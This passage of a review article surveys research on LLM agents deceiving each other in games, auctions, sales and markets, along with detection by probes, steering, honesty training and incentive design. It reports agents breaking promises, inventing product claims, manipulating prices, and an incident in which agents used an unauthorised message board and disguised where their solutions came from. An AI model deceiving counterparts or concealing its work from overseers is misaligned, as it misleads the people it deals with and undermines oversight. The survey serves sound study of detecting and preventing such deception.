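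In the one-shot study, by contrast, Shi and colleagues had a judge model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements, and most of it showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The difference may come from how the two experiments were set up. In the one-shot study, the announcement was assigned, so a model had little reason to treat it as its own promise. In the repeated games, the prompt asked for the planned action and the planned announcement as separate items, which suggests that the two could differ. The model then saw its plan again before announcing and before acting. A plan written in advance is better evidence of intent than an explanation made up afterwards, but this procedure may have encouraged the planning it was meant to detect.

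Repetition often made agents more honest, though not always more cooperative. In the Public Goods game, each player starts with 5 tokens and can contribute to a pool that is multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Both GPT and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the last. By then the Claude agents were earning 6.07 each, which means they had started to contribute. The GPT agents were earning 5.03, close to the 5 that players get when nobody contributes, so they were mostly announcing that they would free-ride and then doing it. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT became less honest, with broken announcements rising from 10% to 33%.

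Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, also found that more cooperative agents are not always more honest. Their agents contribute to a shared pool, sometimes under a manager who can punish them. Without a manager, Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of rounds but rarely lied about it. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager and contributed in 56% to 76% of rounds with one, but it still broke 13% to 33% of its promises. Most models broke promises more often when punishment became anonymous, although GPT-4o's rate rose only from 0% to 2.4%.

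### Broken promises that hurt nobody

The Diner's Dilemma shows why a broken commitment is not always deception. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Switching from cheap to expensive gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to that diner's share of the bill, so each diner always does better by ordering the expensive dish. But if everyone orders it, each diner's net gain is $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

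Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game. They announced they would order the expensive option and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, so each averaged $2.99. GPT agents broke 96.7% of theirs by announcing the cheap option and ordering the expensive one, and each got $2. By the measure that compares what agents announce with what they do, the two groups are about equally deceitful.

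The announcements in the Llama group don't seem to have deceived anyone. The agents rated each other's trustworthiness at 1.07 out of 5, so they clearly didn't believe the announcements. Even a diner that did believe them would have had no reason to change its order, because the expensive option is better whatever the others do. Under Ward's causal definition, deceivers must intend to influence the other agent's decision, and it is difficult to see what decision these announcements were meant to influence. The GPT announcements look more like attempts to exploit the others, but GPT agents rated each other at only 1.17, so the announcements probably deceived hardly anyone either.

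Llama agents did lose out in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged $0.82, while the GPT agents averaged $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 to their $2.62. The researchers attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments and cooperating when others announce the cheap option, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk. Llama lost even more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, which fits this explanation.

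The all-Llama groups fit that explanation less well. There, Llama ordered cheap almost every time even though the others had announced expensive. If the GPT and Claude agents always ordered expensive, the payoffs above imply that Llama ordered cheap in only about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. So Llama cooperated most when the announcements were least encouraging. It may have lost money because it was inclined to cooperate, not because it believed the announcements. In one exception in the full results, two Llama agents earned on average $2.85 more than the three GPT agents they played with. Changing the announcements while keeping the other agents' orders fixed would show whether the announcements affected Llama's orders.

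### Does deception grow with learning?

Agents that learn from their results might mislead others more if doing so gets better results. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolving Deception* with pairs of agents bidding for contracts. GPT-4o plays both the client, who can't check the bidders' claims, and an auditor, who compares the claims with each bidder's private profile. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, while the other can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500. After a session, an agent reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its own instructions.

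With a prompt that didn't mention deception, the share of sessions containing a falsehood rose in all six models after one rewrite. The increase was only 4 to 8 percentage points because the share was already 84% to 94%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 points, and the agents won far more often.

The larger changes are hard to trust. The "before" figures are the same as those for single-turn bidding, where each session has only one turn. The share of deceptive turns should therefore equal the share of deceptive sessions, but for Qwen they are 52% and 88%. The win rates before the rewrite are also odd, because the first bidder won about 6% of contracts and the second about 2%, although the client's instructions were to choose one of them. The study gives much stronger evidence that these models misstate facts in a sales pitch by default than that they learn to do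 so more often.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that deceptive strategies carry over to new scenarios better than honest ones. They base this on runs in which the prompt allowed deception. Even the agents they steered towards honesty made false claims in about 40% of turns, so both groups in the comparison were dishonest. An honest bidder was also at a disadvantage, because it had to admit that it didn't meet one of the client's requirements, while its competitor could hide that it didn't meet the other.

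Agents can also learn to mislead without using language. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a trading agent that Shearer and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, in this case profit. Without being taught to deceive, the agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a reference figure that other market participants rely on, because distorting it was profitable.

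This kind of learning may not need much knowledge of the market. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave an agent simulated trading data but no model of how prices respond to trades. When prices were moderately volatile, the agent found profitable ways to manipulate them even with quite limited data. This is evidence about manipulation more than deception, since moving a price is different from giving another trader a false belief.

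Potential victims can learn too, but in one experiment learning helped them only a little. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated New York with 150 agents trying to reach a destination and 100 adversaries assigned to lure them past billboards. Over ten rounds of training, the share of travellers who reached their destination rose from 46% to as much as 57.3%, but in every round at least 70.7% still passed a billboard. Some may have done so by chance, because the measure counts any traveller that passes a billboard, and the travellers rejected over 90% of the bad advice when they heard it.

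### Is it just fair play?

Almost all of these agents were told to maximise a score, payout or profit, so they may have treated deceit as part of the game, as poker players treat bluffing. Casey and colleagues raise this objection to their own study and reply that a deceptive move is still deceptive when it is rational.

The variation between models helps show whether the deception would occur elsewhere. The same instruction to maximise points led to deception in 6% of Terra's runs and all of Grok's, so the instruction alone doesn't make a model deceive. Real agents will often have similar goals. The default bidding prompt, which asks the agent to highlight its strengths and persuade the client, could easily be given to a real sales agent.

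Still, a model that knows it is playing a game may care less about the harm it does. Casey and colleagues accept this possibility, which would make their rates too high as a guide to deployment. They also argue that a model will behave better if it suspects a test, which would make the rates too low. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The variation with a fatal room doesn't settle the question, because a model that ignores the threat of permanent death may be indifferent to harm or may know that deaths in Minecraft aren't real.

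The experiments all took place in games and simulations, so they can't show how often deployed agents mislead each other in live markets or negotiations. Casey and colleagues mention one incident outside a designed game, investigated in 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents worked together through an unauthorised message board, and some of them tried ways to disguise where their solutions to tasks had come from. In this case, agents cooperated to conceal something rather than deceiving each other.

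## Detecting deception and making honesty pay

An agent that bargains with strangers needs some defence against deception, however often agents mislead each other outside the laboratory. It can try to recognise deception as it happens. Developers can train agents to be honest, and market operators can change the rules so that agents no longer benefit from lying.

### Would the offer pay its sender?

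Diplomacy players learn to distrust offers that sound too good to be true. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, turned that suspicion into arithmetic. Their program extracts from a message the moves it asks the receiver to make (â_R) and the moves the sender promises (â_S). It then uses CICERO's value function, which estimates each player's future score after a given set of moves, to compare these with the moves the two would otherwise make (a_R and a_S):

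- bait = u_R(â_R, â_S) − u_R(a_R, â_S), the receiver's gain from going along if the sender keeps its word
- switch = u_R(â_R, â_S) − u_R(â_R, a_S), the receiver's loss if it goes along and the sender doesn't
- edge = u_S(â_R, a_S) − u_S(a_R, a_S), the sender's gain from a receiver that goes along while the sender follows its own plan

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. In a test on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which were lies by the senders' own account, it flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could turn into moves, so the method is weak on false excuses and feigned loyalty. Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly whether each message was deceptive, flagged nearly half of them, but only 9.5% of those were lies, compared with the 8% expected from flagging at random.

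In the one false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian move and kept the promise, although it could have gained by breaking it. The three numbers measure whether a sender has a motive to deceive, and honest allies often have one too.

In a second set of games, which included CICERO as a player, human reviewers compared promises with final orders and confirmed 73% of the flags. This figure therefore covers only broken commitments. The method also needs a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to both sides. Meta had already trained a model to estimate this for Diplomacy, but in a sale, the buyer's agent will rarely know what the seller stands to gain.

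### Noticing that something is wrong

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) propose a cruder defence for an agent that can't work out what a more sophisticated opponent is doing. Their agents differ in how many layers of "I think that you think" they can handle. The simpler agent infers what its opponent wants from the opponent's moves, assuming that the opponent isn't modelling it. An opponent one layer up can predict those inferences and choose moves that lead to the wrong one.

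The simpler agent can't represent this trick, but it can notice that the moves it sees don't match any of its models' predictions. It then stops relying on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a defensive policy. One test game is a repeated ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to split some money and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. A receiver that starts refusing hurts both itself and the sender, so a sender that expects this has less reason to exploit it. The defence led to more equal outcomes.

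An opponent that reasons more deeply than the agent and knows about the alarm can still manipulate the agent, as long as it stays within the behaviour the agent expects. A more sensitive alarm leaves the deceiver less room, but it also makes the agent walk away from honest partners who behave unusually. Alon and colleagues compare an oversensitive alarm to suspicious or conspiratorial thinking in people.

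A detector can reduce harm even when a deceiver evades it, because evading it can make the deception less effective. In Wang and Wellman's 2020 study of the spoofing trader mentioned earlier, the orders that got past the detectors misled the market less. Similarly, spammers who misspell words to get past a filter end up with a less convincing message. It isn't clear that this carries over to language models, which can reword a false claim many times without making it any less persuasive.

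### Looking inside the model

Someone with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can train a probe on them. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property such as dishonesty. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations from halfway through the 40 layers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. They used training data unrelated to the game Among Us, then tested the probes on the game.

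One probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the deception labels assigned by GPT-4o-mini nearly coincide with the impostor role. A probe that only recognised that the model was playing an impostor would score very well. The lying score has a milder form of the same problem, because crewmates almost never lie. A better test would use only impostors and measure how well the probe separates their lies from the true things they say to win trust.

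A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 messages are deceptive, it will flag 95 deceptive messages and 495 honest ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong.

The same researchers tried sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama 3.3 70B, a feature described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, and one for acts of deception scored 0.851. But turning these features up or down didn't make impostors more honest, so a feature can track deception without causing it. Small changes had no visible effect, and large ones made the model hallucinate.

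Probes are also harder to use when the agents work for different people. A buyer, for example, normally has no access to the activations of the seller's model. A company that hosts both agents could run the probe if both sides trusted it to.

### Tests without reliable labels

To measure how good a detector is, researchers need examples they know are deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

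One reason is role-play. When a prompt casts a model as a secret agent guarding documents, the model may write false statements as a novelist does, without trying to fool anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one such prompt with stage directions about its ramrod posture. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to Among Us, where the impostor is a character in a game.

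A second difficulty is that a model's beliefs may change with the prompt. Researchers commonly label a statement a lie if it contradicts what the model believed under a different prompt, but the model may believe the statement when it makes it. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under questions that normally end a role-play, but it gave up the claim much more easily when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues think Gemini had come to believe the claim in the first case, so a lie detector would be correct not to flag it.

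Looking for statements the model knows are false, instead of for deception, still requires knowing what the model believes. Written reasoning can give clear labels when a model states its plan to deceive, but a detector tested only on those cases may miss deception that the model never writes down.

Evidence from changed circumstances would help distinguish deception from learned behaviour. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be deceiving its owner about needing the toilet, or may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation seems more likely. Shkolnikov's experiment, in which the manager already knows about the insider tip, applies the same logic to a language model.

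An agent's actions can also reveal what it believes. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot produces only words, so when two of its statements conflict, nothing shows which one it believes. In Four Bridges, however, if an informed agent denies knowing which room is deadly and then reliably avoids it, its behavior shows that it knew. Multi-agent games may therefore provide better labels than conversations, though an agent caught this way could still be treating the whole thing as a game.

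### Building agents that don't deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of training an honest agent. The first, path removal, cuts the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision in the causal diagram. During training in the war game described earlier, the signaller then earns only the 1 point for the move that suits its type, so a weak signaller learns to retreat. In the real game, the honest signaller averages 2.8 points instead of 2.9, and the target averages 0.1 points more.

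Their second game shows the weakness of the method. A signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and sends a report to a target, who bets on the number. The signaller usually earns something only if the target bets correctly, but one time in ten it earns more if the target bets on the next number up. Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to lie in those cases and report honestly in the rest, and the target still does best to believe it.

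Path removal fails in this game because the signaller's reward comes entirely through the target's bet. Without that path, every report earns the same reward, so the signaller has nothing to learn and the target gets no useful information. The target can only guess, and is right a third of the time. A sales agent is in much the same position because its whole job is to influence the buyer, so path removal would stop it from informing the buyer as well as from lying.

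The alternative, shielding, leaves the influence in place and checks for deception directly. Training starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever the program finds a policy that earns more reward, it tests that policy against the causal definition of deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it never deceives. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. But it requires an honest policy to start from, and the experiment used only single-step games in which the target's behaviour was fixed.

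Nobody can run such a check on a language model for every situation. Casey and colleagues instead tried two interventions on Qwen3.6-27B, which played the informed agent in Four Bridges alongside three copies of Gemma 4 31B. Honesty steering monitors the model's activations as it generates text. When they fall on the dishonest side of a threshold, it shifts them by an adjustable amount along a direction that separates honest from dishonest text. Adversarial honesty training trains the model itself to prefer honest answers, even when the trainers disturb its inputs in ways meant to make it fail.

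| Condition (49 runs each) | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest | Runs where another agent entered the death room | Informed agent's average score | Warned agents that voiced doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42 | 3 | 4 | 92% | 1.80 | 2 of 20 |
| Steering, setting 0 | 33 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 1.76 | 6 of 42 |
| Steering, setting 12 | 17 | 12 | 20 | 69% | 1.71 | 13 of 85 |
| Steering, setting 24 | 2 | 14 | 33 | 12% | 1.33 | 26 of 141 |
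| Steering, setting 36 | 0 | 4 | 45 | 0% | 1.27 | 6 of 147 |
| Honesty training | 3 | 0 | 46 | 22% | 1.37 | 52 of 141 |

Deception fell from 86% of runs to 0% with the strongest steering and to 6% with honesty training. The 0% figure excludes four mixed runs. When every run with a deceptive act is counted, the rates are 8% for the strongest steering and 6% for honesty training, so the two did about equally well.

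They differed much more in whether the other agents believed them. The trained model gave one-line warnings, and 37% of the agents it warned voiced doubt. One replied that the rules made the deadly room impossible to identify, so the warning was probably a trick to keep a food room free. The strongly steered model wrote longer warnings, and only 4% of the agents it warned voiced doubt.

Qwen scored poorly when it was honest. Both honest versions scored less than the 1.5 points that an informed agent could expect if everyone heeded its warning and chance decided who shared a room. Casey and colleagues suggest that the Gemma agents, which responded faster, took the good rooms first, but the researchers can't rule out that the interventions also made Qwen a worse player. They found no sign of this in the games, but they had capped Qwen's private notes at 300 characters. When they replayed a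 game without the cap, the most strongly steered version got stuck repeating itself.

Steering could therefore still work, despite the failure to steer impostors in Among Us. According to Casey and colleagues, the method's inventors had already used it to suppress deception by impostors in that game. The lower score may be harder to overcome, because it gives someone choosing an agent to bargain on their behalf a reason to leave out the honesty training.

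### Rules under which the truth pays

Economists have studied this problem for decades, and their best-known result is the revelation principle, which dates to Allan Gibbard's work in 1973. If a set of rules produces an outcome when everyone plays strategically, another set of rules can produce the same outcome with everyone reporting their private information truthfully. The new rules do this by taking each participant's report and applying the strategy that participant would have used under the old ones.

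Suppose two bidders enter a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid. If each is equally likely to value the item at any amount from $0 to $100, each should bid half of what it is worth to them. The auctioneer could instead ask for their true values, halve them, and run the same auction. Bidders would then gain nothing by lying, because the auctioneer already lowers their bids exactly as they would have.

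The principle doesn't eliminate the losses involved in getting honest reports, and the truthful version is no fairer or more efficient than the original. If a used-car platform pays more for cars described as good, sellers will describe every car as good. To get honest descriptions, the platform must offer something that only the owner of a good car would choose, such as a higher price with a smaller chance of a sale, which leaves some good cars unsold.

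Peer prediction is used when nobody can check the truth but several agents have seen evidence of it. Suppose half of all cars are good, and two inspectors each judge a car correctly 80% of the time. An inspector who thinks the car is good should expect the other to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So a platform can treat a report of "good" as a 68% forecast that the other inspector will also say "good", and a report of "bad" as a 32% forecast. It pays each inspector $1 minus the squared error of the forecast. If the other inspector is honest, an honest report earns 78 cents on average and a lie earns 65.

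The weak point is collusion, because two inspectors who call every car good earn 90 cents each without inspecting any. This is a concern for anyone planning to use AI inspectors, since two copies of the same model could easily settle on this pattern, or could make the same mistakes and be paid for agreeing.

Conditional disclosure addresses a different fear, that the other side will use the truth against whoever reveals it. A seller who would accept $6,000 won't say so if the buyer will then offer exactly $6,000. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2023 that agents can reach efficient agreements they otherwise couldn't if they can reveal information on condition that doing so won't leave them worse off. The seller's agent might disclose its minimum only to a buyer's agent that is committed to splitting the gain. Software could in principle prove such a commitment by showing its code. This is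 difficult for a language model, because nobody can yet verify a commitment by inspecting billions of weights.

### Why silence can give a seller away

If sellers can prove what their cars are worth, the market may not need to reward honesty at all. Grossman and Milgrom each made this "unravelling" argument in 1981. Suppose a car is equally likely to be worth any of ten amounts, from $1,000 to $10,000 in steps of $1,000, and buyers pay the average value for an unproven car. Any seller whose car is worth more than that will prove it, which lowers the average for those who are left:

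| Values still unproven | Price of an unproven car | Sellers who now prove their car's value |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $5,500 | $6,000 and above |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 and $5,000 |
| $1,000 to $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $1,000 and $2,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | none |

In the end, only the worst car has no proof of quality, and buyers know that a car without proof is the worst one. Sellers can therefore no longer deceive buyers by withholding information.

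The argument works only if proof is free and can't be faked. If proof costs $1,200, the three cheapest cars stay unproven and sell for $2,000 each, because the owner of the $3,000 car would net only $1,800 by proving its value. Buyers must also know that the seller has the evidence. In the original version of Four Bridges, nobody knew that any agent was informed, so an agent's silence revealed nothing.

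AI agents could meet these conditions for some kinds of information. A digitally signed service record costs almost nothing to send and is hard to fake. But somebody still has to inspect the gearbox, and an agent can't easily prove that it knows of no faults. Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from what they see, and some evidence suggests that language models don't.

### Reputation, verification and penalties in practice

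In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 buy and sell expert services, as when only the mechanic knows whether a car needs a big or small repair. The big repair costs the expert 6 and fixes any problem, while the small one costs 2 and fixes only small problems. A customer whose problem is solved gains 10 minus the price.

In theory, verification should solve this. If customers can see which repair they got and pay the price listed for it, they should pick an expert who charges 7 for one repair and 3 for the other, because that expert makes a profit of 1 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. But the GPT-5.1 customers focused on how low the prices were, not on the incentives they gave the expert, and verification worked no better than having no rules. Reputation, based on each customer's own experience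 with an expert over 16 rounds, had small and inconsistent effects.

Liability, which forces experts to solve the customer's problem, did better. It brought every customer into one-off markets, though experts could still overcharge. Instructing the experts to care about fairness or total welfare nearly eliminated fraud, but it shifted most of the gains to customers, and a business would have to choose to instruct its own agent this way.

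Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, made reputation more effective by designing the penalty carefully. Their agents wrote product listings and competed for sales. Under competitive pressure, they invented product attributes at rates of 63% to 80%, even when told to be honest. The agents saw only some of each product's true attributes, so many of these inventions may have been guesses made to win a sale rather than claims they knew were false.

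The platform in this simulation can't check the listings. It sees only the share of buyers who complain, D, and some of those complain by mistake. It lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

The threshold τ allows for the complaints that even an honest seller receives. The term 1 + λr increases the penalty for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less and so complain less often when misled. With the simulation's λ of about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation. A lower reputation reduces a seller's sales, which protects buyers even if the seller keeps lying.

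To change what the agents wrote, the researchers had to add a reminder whenever a seller's rating fell, prompting it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. Agents with the penalty and the reminder invented far less than agents whose ratings stayed high whatever they wrote. A control with similarly timed notes indicated that the extra prompting alone didn't explain the drop. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correcting reasoning. So these agents respond to incentives, but they may need someone to point out that lying can lose them sales. A seller that profits from lying has little reason to install the reminder, so the platform would have to supply it.

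The platform also needs honest sellers to calibrate the penalty. It sets τ using the sellers with the fewest complaints, which it assumes are nearly honest. Yang and colleagues say that this works as long as such sellers are the largest group, and that the platform can look at a smaller share of the market if liars are common. That share might be very small in a market of agents like theirs, which invented attributes most of the time.
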